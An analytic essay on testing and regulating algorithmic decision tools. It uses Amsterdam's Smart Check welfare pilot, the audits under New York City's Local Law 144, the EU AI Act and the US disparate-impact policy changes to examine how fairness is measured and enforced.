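The usual step after a test on stored data is a silent trial, also called shadow mode. The model scores real cases as they arrive, but the people deciding those cases don't see the scores. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for such trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 silent trials in medicine across 16 countries. A silent trial can reveal problems that don't show up in stored data, such as an input that is often missing when the model needs it, or a score that arrives too late to use.

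*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a silent trial in a rental assistance programme. In September 2022, researchers used their model to list 100 people at risk of becoming homeless within a year, but left the decisions to the existing process. Over the next year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services. Only 12 of the 100 received rental assistance, and by the researchers' count the model would have reached 17 people the existing process missed. The researchers planned a randomised trial next, because a silent trial cannot show whether the assistance would have helped.

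It also cannot show how staff act on a recommendation or how the public responds to the rule. Only a pilot can show that. Because a pilot affects real people, the organisation should decide beforehand what would make it stop the pilot. A usable stopping rule specifies a measure, a limit, the dates or number of cases at which somebody checks, and the person who must act if the limit is crossed.

The simplest form of monitoring checks each period separately. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, for example, recalculates bias measures for each batch of live data and raises an alert when the confidence interval falls outside an allowed range, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026). But one month may provide too little data to confirm a modest gap, even if the gap recurs every month. The paper therefore proposes a CUSUM (cumulative sum) monitor, which adds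 up small excesses over the tolerated gap. If a city tolerates a gap of 2 percentage points and sets the alarm at a total excess of 5, monthly gaps of 4, 3 and 5 points add excesses of 2, 1 and 3. The total reaches 6 in the third month and triggers the alarm. If each monthly figure is uncertain by 6 points either way, checking the months separately would not have triggered an alert.

A model that is changed during a pilot needs a new fairness check. *Just Trial Once* (2025) warns that an update can be more accurate on average while doing worse for an important group, so better accuracy is not enough to justify releasing it.

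### What Amsterdam wanted to build

When somebody applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews the application and can pass it to investigators. They may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home, and the investigation may delay payment. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, a city official told reporters for the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

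In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations and a larger share that uncovered a real problem. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the stated aim was to keep people from going into debt by receiving money they would later have to repay, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

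The model used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. It did not use sex, nationality or age, and the developers also avoided postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each input adds to a score. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56 as "investigation-worthy". An enforcement employee would then check the flag, a colleague would investigate if necessary, and a third person would make the final decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register.

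The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than 50% of these cases had the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The figures differ because everyone in the training data had already given somebody a reason to investigate, so the model had hardly any examples of applications that raised no suspicion. The city also admitted that the labels depended partly on the judgement of whoever assigned them.

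### Advice, objections and spending

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved. Other advisers were more critical. Sennay Ghebreab, whose university laboratory the city also consulted, warns that a model trained on past investigations can inherit their biases.

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. Its comments led the city to use fewer inputs and drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate.

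The city went ahead with Smart Check although the council had asked it to stop. *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, on the city's research platform openresearch.amsterdam, presents the project as an example of citizen participation and calls the council's input "valuable" without mentioning that request. Amsterdam's elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, shortly before the pilot.

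The city later estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It cautioned that the total was uncertain because existing staff had done much of the work. If the projected savings had been real, they would have covered the cost within three months. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, questioned whether the money would have been better spent on staff who deal with people in person.

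### The first model's results

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This "pre-pilot" resembled a silent trial, except that the analysts scored the applications afterwards instead of as they came in.

The table shows the first model's results by nationality, as Lighthouse Reports published them. The base rates are calculated from the other figures.

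| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (needed investigation) | 47% | 60% |
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |

As with COMPAS, critics and defenders could cite different measures. The false positive rate was higher for non-Dutch applicants, but the false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants.

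The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it considered too narrowly focused on efficiency. By the city's chosen measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

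The measure is also more practical to calculate than the false positive rate. The city has to investigate only the flagged applications and count the other applicants, whereas the false positive rate also requires knowing how many unflagged applications were in order.

But equal false positive shares can still leave honest applicants with unequal risks of being wrongly flagged. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to 13.7%, those wrong flags would have fallen on the 40% of non-Dutch applicants whose applications were in order, giving each of them a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for their Dutch counterparts.

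### Does narrowing one gap always widen another?

Mathematically, reducing bias by one definition does not have to increase it by another. Lighthouse Reports compare fairness testing to a game of whack-a-mole and claim that such a reduction "will always" increase bias by another definition, as do many other accounts. The theorems show that if base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, the measures cannot generally all be equal across groups. A rule that is far from equal on several measures can still move closer to equality on all of them.

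Amsterdam's figures provide a counterexample. Suppose the city had cancelled a random third of the first model's flags for non-Dutch applicants. The table gives the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in percentage points.

| Measure | First model | A third of non-Dutch flags cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 0.8 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 3.4 |
| True positive rate | 14.8 | 4.9 |
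| False positive share | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Four gaps shrink and none grows. The false discovery rate stays the same because a random third of the flags contains the same proportion of correct and incorrect flags as the full set. This would be a bad policy because it treats people differently by nationality and misses many faulty applications, but it shows that the trade-off is not automatic.

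The city's correction narrowed the gap in false positives but widened the gap in false discovery rates. It also widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. Both drawbacks arose from using one method on one set of data. The theorems do not cover the effect on parents, because they compare several measures for the same groups, not the same measure for different groups.

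### Reweighting the training data

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. It did the opposite for the other cases.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the training data contain 100 people from each group, and that 60 of the non-Western and 45 of the Western applicants are labeled "investigation-worthy". Counting each of those non-Western cases as 0.875 of a case and each of those Western cases as 1.17 gives both groups about 52.5 investigation-worthy cases. Similar weights bring the remaining cases to 47.5 in each group. The weighted data then show no overall difference between the groups, so the trained model is less likely to use an input as a warning sign merely because it is common among non-Western applicants.

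This worked on the stored data. The false positive share was now almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking applications to investigate. The city had not tried to correct any other gap, and men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

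The success was less certain than it looked. The experts had re-investigated the applications the first model flagged, but the reweighted model would have flagged some different ones. Unless somebody re-investigated those too, their labels came from the old screening process. If the city used the same applications to choose the weights and check the result, part of the improvement may also have been luck.

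Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, raised another objection before the pilot. He wrote that equal results for migrants overall would not rule out unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postcodes.

### The 2023 pilot

The pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the Algorithm Register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and its flags now had consequences. The city promised in the register to monitor quality and fairness closely, but the entry gives no numerical limit for stopping the pilot.

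The gaps reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse found that applicants with children were also more likely to be wrongly flagged, a gap the city had not looked for. Investigations rose instead of falling, and the flagged applications were about as likely to need investigation as those caseworkers used to pick.

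Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot.

### Why the results changed

Lighthouse convincingly blames the rise in investigations on the cut-off. A model trained on data in which half the cases needed investigation will give scores that are too high when few applicants need it. Suppose that 7% of applicants really needed investigation, and that people with the same outcome looked alike in the training data and among the applicants. Someone with a score of 0.56 would then have only about a 9% chance of needing investigation, and the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94 to flag only people with at least a 56% chance. Neither assumption is quite right, because the 7% is the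 share that caseworkers flagged, and ordinary applications probably look less suspicious than those in the training data. Even so, the cut-off was almost certainly too low.

It is less clear that the cut-off caused the reversal. A gap can change direction as a cut-off rises, for instance if many women score just above 0.56 but few score above 0.80. The city could check this without new investigations, because everyone above a higher cut-off was already flagged in the pilot. Lighthouse received only totals for each group, so it could not run this check.

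Lower base rates do not explain the reversal by nationality well. If the reweighted model had equal false positive shares on data with base rates of 47% and 60%, its false positive rate was about a third higher for non-Dutch applicants. When nearly all applications are in order, the false positive share nearly equals the false positive rate. A fall in base rates in both groups should therefore have produced more wrong flags for non-Dutch applicants, not Dutch ones.

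Reweighting may have overcorrected. It made the model rely less on warning signs common among non-Western applicants and more on those common among Western ones. If the two groups differed less among ordinary applicants than among people under investigation, the model would have flagged too many Dutch applicants. The city did not reweight by sex, so this does not directly explain the reversal between men and women, though the new weights could have contributed to it indirectly.

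The labels could also be responsible, since investigators may have been quicker to clear women and Dutch applicants, whoever had flagged them. The city's analysis found that caseworkers, too, had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. But the pre-pilot showed the opposite pattern for the model, so this explanation works only if the experts judged differently when nothing depended on the result. The city could test it by having two investigators independently judge the same files with sex and nationality removed.

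The gap between women and men may well be due to chance. Suppose that 800 men and 800 women applied, and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The confidence interval would range from women being 8% less likely than men to be wrongly flagged to 61% more likely. If the rates were 30% and 36.6%, the same relative gap would be statistically significant. At the lower rates, a reliable test would need about 3,200 people of each sex, or four times as many applications as the pilot. De Koning's extra 12 months would have supplied most of those applications.

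The time of year may also matter. The pre-pilot covered 11 months during the pandemic, while the pilot covered a few months in spring and summer, when different people may apply for welfare. Lighthouse does not examine this possibility.

Comparing the model with caseworkers over the same months would have shown whether the applicants had changed or the model was at fault. The accounts disagree on whether this comparison was possible. The Pulitzer Center story says that a person reviewed each application at the same time, but Lighthouse says that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. Both accounts could be true if staff handled every application after the model had labelled it.

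Privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so Lighthouse sent it code to run and received the totals. According to *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse believes this arrangement is the first of its kind. The totals cover sex, age, nationality and parenthood separately, so they cannot be used to answer de Zwart's question about migrant women. The city also failed to reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some of its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report.

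A better pilot could have settled much of this. The city could have assigned each application at random to the model or to a caseworker, and investigated a small random sample of the applications that neither flagged. It could then have estimated the base rates, though it would have had to investigate some people whom nobody suspected.

### A mistaken aim or a safeguard that worked?

De Zwart and the Participation Council saw the failure as confirmation that the city should never have tried. De Zwart argues that governments should not use data on past behaviour to predict what individual citizens will do, and that the city could instead look for people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. Amnesty International also wants a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government, and wants agencies to stop using them in the meantime (van Trigt, 2026).

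The pilot is weak evidence for this position because the position does not depend on error rates. The Participation Council objected before the city had any results, and de Zwart objected when the reweighted model seemed to have passed its fairness test. Whether a city may score every applicant to find a few faulty applications is a political question that no trial can answer. But the pilot removed the main argument for the model. The model led to more investigations and was no better at choosing them, so it had no benefit to weigh against its risks, whatever explains the reversed gaps.

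On the more favourable reading, the city tried a risky system on a limited number of people, measured the results honestly and abandoned it. Other agencies have been slower to act. The Dutch benefits agency still uses an algorithm that the national Court of Audit criticised in May 2025, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026). The agency uses it to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit and offer them help. The auditors worried that the agency could also use the information parents gave it to look for fraud.

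Amsterdam's safeguard worked only in part, though. The register lists September 2023 as the pilot's end date, two months before Groot Wassink announced his decision, so the bias seems to have prevented an extension rather than cut the pilot short. Because there was no numerical limit on bias, the outcome depended on an official being willing to stop. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm.

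Stopping the trial also meant returning to screening by caseworkers, which the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, considers this return a decision too, and one that avoids the problem. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025, when the Pulitzer Center story appeared.

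## What the law requires before and during use

Amsterdam chose its own measure of fairness and started its pilot without a numerical limit on bias. Most laws on decision rules also leave the measure and any limit to the organisation. Legislators have been more willing to require a test, a document or a human overseer than to limit the gap between groups.

The table compares four sets of rules that require some form of testing. The last two cover only government bodies.

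| | New York City, hiring | EU, high-risk AI | US federal agencies | Canadian federal departments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A tool that substantially assists or replaces a hiring or promotion decision | A listed use, such as hiring or credit scoring | AI output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on people | A system that makes or supports a decision about a client |
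| Who tests | An independent auditor, every year | The provider, usually without an outside check | The agency | The department, with peer review for riskier systems |
| What they measure | Selection or scoring rates and impact ratios | Accuracy, biases in the data and risks to rights | Performance in realistic conditions and likely effects | Unintended bias in the data and the model |
| Pass mark | None | The provider sets its own | None | None |
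| What becomes public | A summary of the audit | A database entry with the instructions for use | A list of AI uses | The impact assessment |
| What people must supervise | Nothing | The system in use | The system in use, with a route for appeals | Final decisions at the two highest risk levels |

### New York City's yearly audit

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool in advance. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first such law in the country.

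The auditor calculates a rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, so the audit covers Black women, whom pymetrics' standard release test left out. If the tool selects people, the rate is the selection rate. If the tool only gives scores, the auditor uses a "scoring rate", the share of the group that scores above the median for everyone in the data. The audit reports these rates and the impact ratios.

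Because the cut-off is the median, the auditor doesn't need to know how each employer uses the scores. But few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose that 540 of 1,000 men and 460 of 1,000 women score above the median, so the published ratio is 0.85. If the employer interviews the 100 highest scorers, and 60 of them are men and 40 are women, the ratio for interviews is 0.67.

The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, though a rejected applicant might cite it in a discrimination case. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, notes that early news reports nevertheless said companies had to prove their hiring software was free of bias. The law also leaves out age, disability and pregnancy, which earlier research cited in the paper attributes partly to industry lobbying. Auditors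 may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues tried to find every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because they knew of no central list. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The researchers found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits, each for one tool and one kind of position.

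Auditors may use "test data" when real use has produced too few records for a statistically significant audit, and 16% of the reports used it. Some audits used scores from a random-number generator. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the ratios come out close to 1 no matter how the real tool treats people. Other test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

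Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but the law lets auditors pool records from several employers and jobs, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. The pymetrics records showed how much a pooled ratio can hide. Gerchick and colleagues also noticed many identical figures in the reports JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted about HireVue's tools. Pooling could be an innocent explanation, but an applicant to JetBlue could not tell whose results the report described.

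About 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found that 96% of the ratios in 13 reports were above 0.8. The two results can both be right, because one audit contains many ratios. If each ratio had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, an audit with 17 ratios would have an even chance of containing at least one low ratio.

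In addition, 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible under the law's definition because auditors must divide by the highest rate. This generally happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

Missing data was the most serious weakness. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range of selection rates that a group might really have had. If s of a group's n known applicants succeeded, and x further applicants have no recorded group, the group's true rate lies between

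s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group and were rejected, and the upper limit that they all belonged to it and were selected. Suppose a tool selects 50% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants (90 of 200), a ratio of 0.90. If another 100 applicants did not state their race, the Black selection rate could be anywhere from 30% (90 of 300) to 63% (190 of 300), and the ratio anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27.

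On these assumptions, 70% of the published ratios could really have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this is a worst case, because the unknown applicants cannot all belong to every group at once. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. In the example, if Black people made up a fifth of the known applicants, only 20 of the 100 unknown ones would be Black, and the ratio would be at least 0.82 (90/220 divided by 50%).

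An auditor could narrow the range further, because the employer knows which of the 100 unknown applicants the tool selected. If it selected 45 of them, only the other 55 could be Black applicants it rejected, and the lowest possible rate would be 90/255, or 35%, instead of 30%. Requiring audits to report how many unknown applicants the tool selected would make them considerably more informative with almost no extra work.

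One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of bias, but it did not publish the size of each group or the number of applicants with missing data. One auditing firm said tools had "passed" even when it lacked data on most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm gave a failing result.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public archive, a standard format, permanent copies of old audits and a wider set of protected groups. These changes would make published audits easier to find and compare, but would not lead more employers to publish them.

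### Employers who decide that the law does not cover them

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers, and 18 had posted an audit. These figures don't measure how many employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. Each employer decides whether its tool meets this definition and doesn't have to publish the decision. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has no such tool, or has decided that its tool falls outside the definition.

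An employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight, and a recruiter's reading of the CV and a written test 30% each, needs an audit. If it changes the weights to 30%, 35% and 35%, it does not need one, although a poor score can still keep somebody from getting the job. An employer can also say that its recruiters merely take the score into account. That is hard to disprove, and even if true it may offer applicants little protection, because participants in the four-minute screening experiment mostly reproduced the AI's bias although they were free to ignore its advice.

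This discretion also makes the published audits poor evidence about hiring tools in general. An employer that gets a bad result in a private test has a reason to decide that the law does not cover its tool. Wright and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8.

### Two complaints in two years

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, judged that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had trouble spotting violations, particularly when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit (Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025).

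*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT company, reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17. It also reports that the department had received only two complaints about such tools, and that when the auditors made 12 test calls to the city to complain, staff sent three to the right place.

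Poor call handling explains only part of this. A system that relies on complaints depends on people knowing they have something to complain about, and an applicant rejected by an undisclosed tool doesn't know the tool exists. Even an applicant who knows about it sees only her own result.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Their firm, DCI Consulting, carries out the audits the law requires and would gain from stricter enforcement. The department also has more money and staff, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission (WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026)). It is uncertain whether the department will use the added resources to police hiring tools, since it also polices many other kinds of business.

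### What the EU AI Act asks of providers

The EU AI Act follows the pattern of product-safety law. The provider has most of the duties and must show that a high-risk system meets the requirements before selling it or putting it into use. The European Commission expected 5–15% of AI systems to count as high-risk, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Credit scoring counts as high-risk, so the invented bank would be covered if it operated in the EU. Because it builds its own rule, it would have the duties of both a provider and a deployer.

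| Article | What the provider must do | What this could mean at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and test against measures and limits fixed in advance | Decide before the test that false positive rates may differ by at most, say, 5 points |
| 10, data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine them for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination | Ask what happened to the reliable borrowers whom its officers refused, who are missing from the records |
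| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its output, disregard it and stop the system | Show loan officers what lies behind a score and let them overrule it |
| 15, accuracy | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions for use | State that the rule is right 86% of the time |

Article 9 stops a provider from choosing its measure after seeing the results. But the Act doesn't specify which measure to choose or what the limit should be. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what kinds or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable. The bank's false positive rates differ by 15 points, so its rule would fail with a limit of 5 points and pass with a limit of 20. The bank would have to judge that the remaining risk was acceptable, and a regulator could disagree. EU discrimination law would still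 apply, and it sets no general figure either.

Article 10 also bears on distribution shift. As far as the intended purpose requires, the data must reflect the place and setting in which people will use the system. A provider that tests a rule on borrowers in one city and sells it for use in another should therefore be able to explain why the test is still relevant. Where appropriate, the instructions for use must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups.

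### Who checks the provider

For hiring, credit, welfare and most other listed uses, the provider checks its own system, compiles the technical documentation, signs a declaration that the system conforms and registers it in an EU database. Few of these providers will need the outside assessment in the Commission's cost study. Outside bodies mainly assess some biometric systems, as well as products such as medical devices that already needed independent approval. National authorities can ask for the documents later. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

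Self-assessment is practical because the provider's staff have the code and the data, but it also lets the provider run a small test that is unlikely to find a gap. New York's audits suggest that hiring an outsider does not solve this problem when the outsider is allowed to use pooled or random data. A regulator that can demand the underlying records after a complaint may be a better check than either, if it has enough skilled staff to examine them.

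Deployers must also follow the instructions, monitor the system, and make sure that any input data they control are relevant and representative. Public bodies, and companies that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance, must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. A private employer that buys a hiring tool does not have to make that assessment.

### Oversight and awareness

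Under the Act, the provider must make human oversight possible, and the deployer must assign it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The provider must also enable those people to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, this appears to be the first EU provision that names a cognitive bias.

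The duty falls on the provider, which has less control over the problem than the deployer. Over-reliance depends partly on how a system presents its advice, which the provider decides, but also on workload, incentives and office culture, which the deployer decides. A provider that displays a warning on every screen still cannot give a recruiter more than four minutes to review five CVs. Awareness is also unlikely to be enough, since the biased model in the Commission's own experiment influenced professionals despite a warning.

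*Automation Bias in the AI Act* recommends that technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the duty can change with the evidence. This would help most if the standards also required providers to test overseers together with the system. A provider could then learn whether its warnings have any effect.

### Technical standards and the new dates

The details should come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The Commission made its request in May 2023, and the standards bodies were still working on the standards in early 2025. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* expresses doubt that they will settle all the difficult questions of value. A standard can specify how the bank should document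 its choice between false positive rates and selection rates, but engineers on a committee have no obvious authority to decide which matters more.

The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties partly because the standards were delayed. Under the Digital Omnibus, duties for listed uses such as hiring and credit now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Many older guides still give August 2026. Until December 2027, a European employer can use a hiring tool without any of the tests described above, although discrimination and data protection law already apply.

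### Rules for US and Canadian government bodies

In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office governs federal agencies' own use of AI. AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results and write an impact assessment. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train its operators, and offer those affected a chance to appeal. An agency that cannot see a vendor's code may test the system by sending it queries and studying the answers, much as in a paired-input test. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, but their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

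The memorandum replaced one from March 2024 that had instructed agencies to look for significant disparities between demographic groups and reduce them. The 2025 version still mentions civil rights but omits that instruction. An agency can therefore test overall accuracy thoroughly without calculating a rate for any group. Such a test can miss a problem like the one in PATTERN, the prison tool, whose accuracy hardly changed while its errors about Black men grew.

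Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to test the data and the model for unintended bias before launch. The department must also complete an assessment questionnaire about the project, and the answers place the system at one of four impact levels. Systems at the second level or above need a peer review, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision. The department publishes the completed assessment, so outsiders can see how it judged the risks.

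Grading duties by risk is sensible, because a tool that sorts letters does not need the same scrutiny as one that refuses benefits. The weak point is that the directive relies on a person to make the final decision in the most serious cases, and a person who sees one file at a time cannot notice a gap between groups. The directive doesn't cover private companies. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that would have covered them, lapsed in January 2025.

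### California and Colorado

California's employment rules on automated decision systems, in force since October 2025, do not require bias testing. But if an applicant sues, the employer's efforts to test for bias, or lack of them, count as evidence. A court may consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, the results, and what the employer did about them. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years.

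California's approach deals better with bad tests than New York's does. An audit based on random numbers is unlikely to help an employer if a judge can examine its quality. A test that found a problem can also count against an employer that did nothing about it. That gives employers a reason to fix the problem, but it may also discourage nervous ones from testing. California reduces that risk by letting the absence of testing count against them too.

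The state's separate privacy rules on automated decisions apply from January 2027, and only where a company decides without human involvement. The rules define involvement more strictly than New York does. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The professionals in the Commission's experiment came close to meeting that description, but the biased model still influenced them. A company with similar reviewers could therefore fall outside the rules and still make biased decisions. Employers have two sets of state rules to follow, and PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes an "increasingly complex compliance landscape".

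Colorado's 2024 act went further than either. It required reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which included unequal effects as well as unequal treatment. Deployers were to assess each high-risk system every year, offer an appeal with human review where feasible, and report any discrimination they found to the state's attorney general. Lawmakers then moved the start date from February to June 2026, so employers may need to check older summaries against the current statute. In a December 2025 order, the president singled out the act, arguing that a ban on unequal effects could force AI models to give false answers.

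### The federal retreat from disparate impact

That order followed a broader change in federal policy. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop relying on disparate impact (Executive Order 14281). The EEOC then decided that by 30 September 2025 it would close every pending charge based only on disparate impact. It would send the workers letters giving them 90 days to sue, according to Franczek's *EEOC to Close All Pending Disparate Impact Investigations by September 30, 2025*. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the law against race discrimination by organisations that receive federal money.

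Title VII, the employment law, was harder to change because Congress wrote disparate impact into it in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion therefore reinterprets the statute. The opinion treats disparate impact as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination and makes each step of a claim harder for the worker.

| Step | What the 1991 text requires | How the Office of Legal Counsel reads it |
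|---|---|---|
| Cause | The worker shows that a particular practice causes the disparity | The worker needs specific proof from the start of the case that this practice, and no outside factor, is responsible |
| Justification | The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | It is enough that the practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful", and courts should presume that it is job-related |
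| Alternative | The worker identifies an alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt | The worker needs particular evidence that the alternative is available and equally effective |

For a hiring model, the second row matters most. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer whose test had an adverse impact was expected to validate it by producing evidence that it measures or predicts job performance. Under the new reading, a model that does slightly better than picking names at random might be justified, however wide the gap between groups. The third row resembles Upstart's position in its dispute with its monitor, and could rule out most alternatives for the same reason.

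Proving the cause may be easier with software than with human recruiters, though. A scoring rule is a single, identifiable practice that leaves a record of every decision, and an expert can run it again on the same applicants.

### The government's reasons and the critics' reply

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every job requirement affects some protected group more than another, so an employer that fears liability for unequal results will track its results by race and adjust its decisions to make them more equal. New Haven did this when it threw out its firefighters' exam. The Constitution bars the government from discriminating by race, and the office argues that the government may not pressure private employers into doing so either. According to the Justice Department, the new reading lets companies use aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores without fear of liability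 merely because results differ between groups. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that it would let businesses "hire based on performance".

The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply that the conflict does not exist. In the abstract of their essay, in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they argue that the text of Title VII does not require racial proportionality, that the opinion offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate, and that the opinion disregards decades of Supreme Court decisions. Kim, with Manish Raghavan, has also criticised developers who train models to pass the four-fifths rule. A person can consider that ratio a poor measure and still believe that employers should have to justify practices that exclude people unequally.

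On the wording of the statute, the critics have the stronger case. "Business necessity" implies more than convenience, and Congress added the phrase in 1991 after the Supreme Court had made the employer's defence easier. The government's point about incentives is harder to dismiss. pymetrics rebuilt models because of their selection rates by race, and its scientists would probably not have done so without the four-fifths rule. But race was not an input to those models, and every applicant faced the same rule. The two sides mainly disagree about whether choosing the model with the smaller racial gap in selection rates, when two models predict equally well, discriminates against the group that would have done better under the other model. The Office of Legal Counsel's reasoning suggests that it can. The doctrine's defenders think the choice removes a barrier that the employer never needed.

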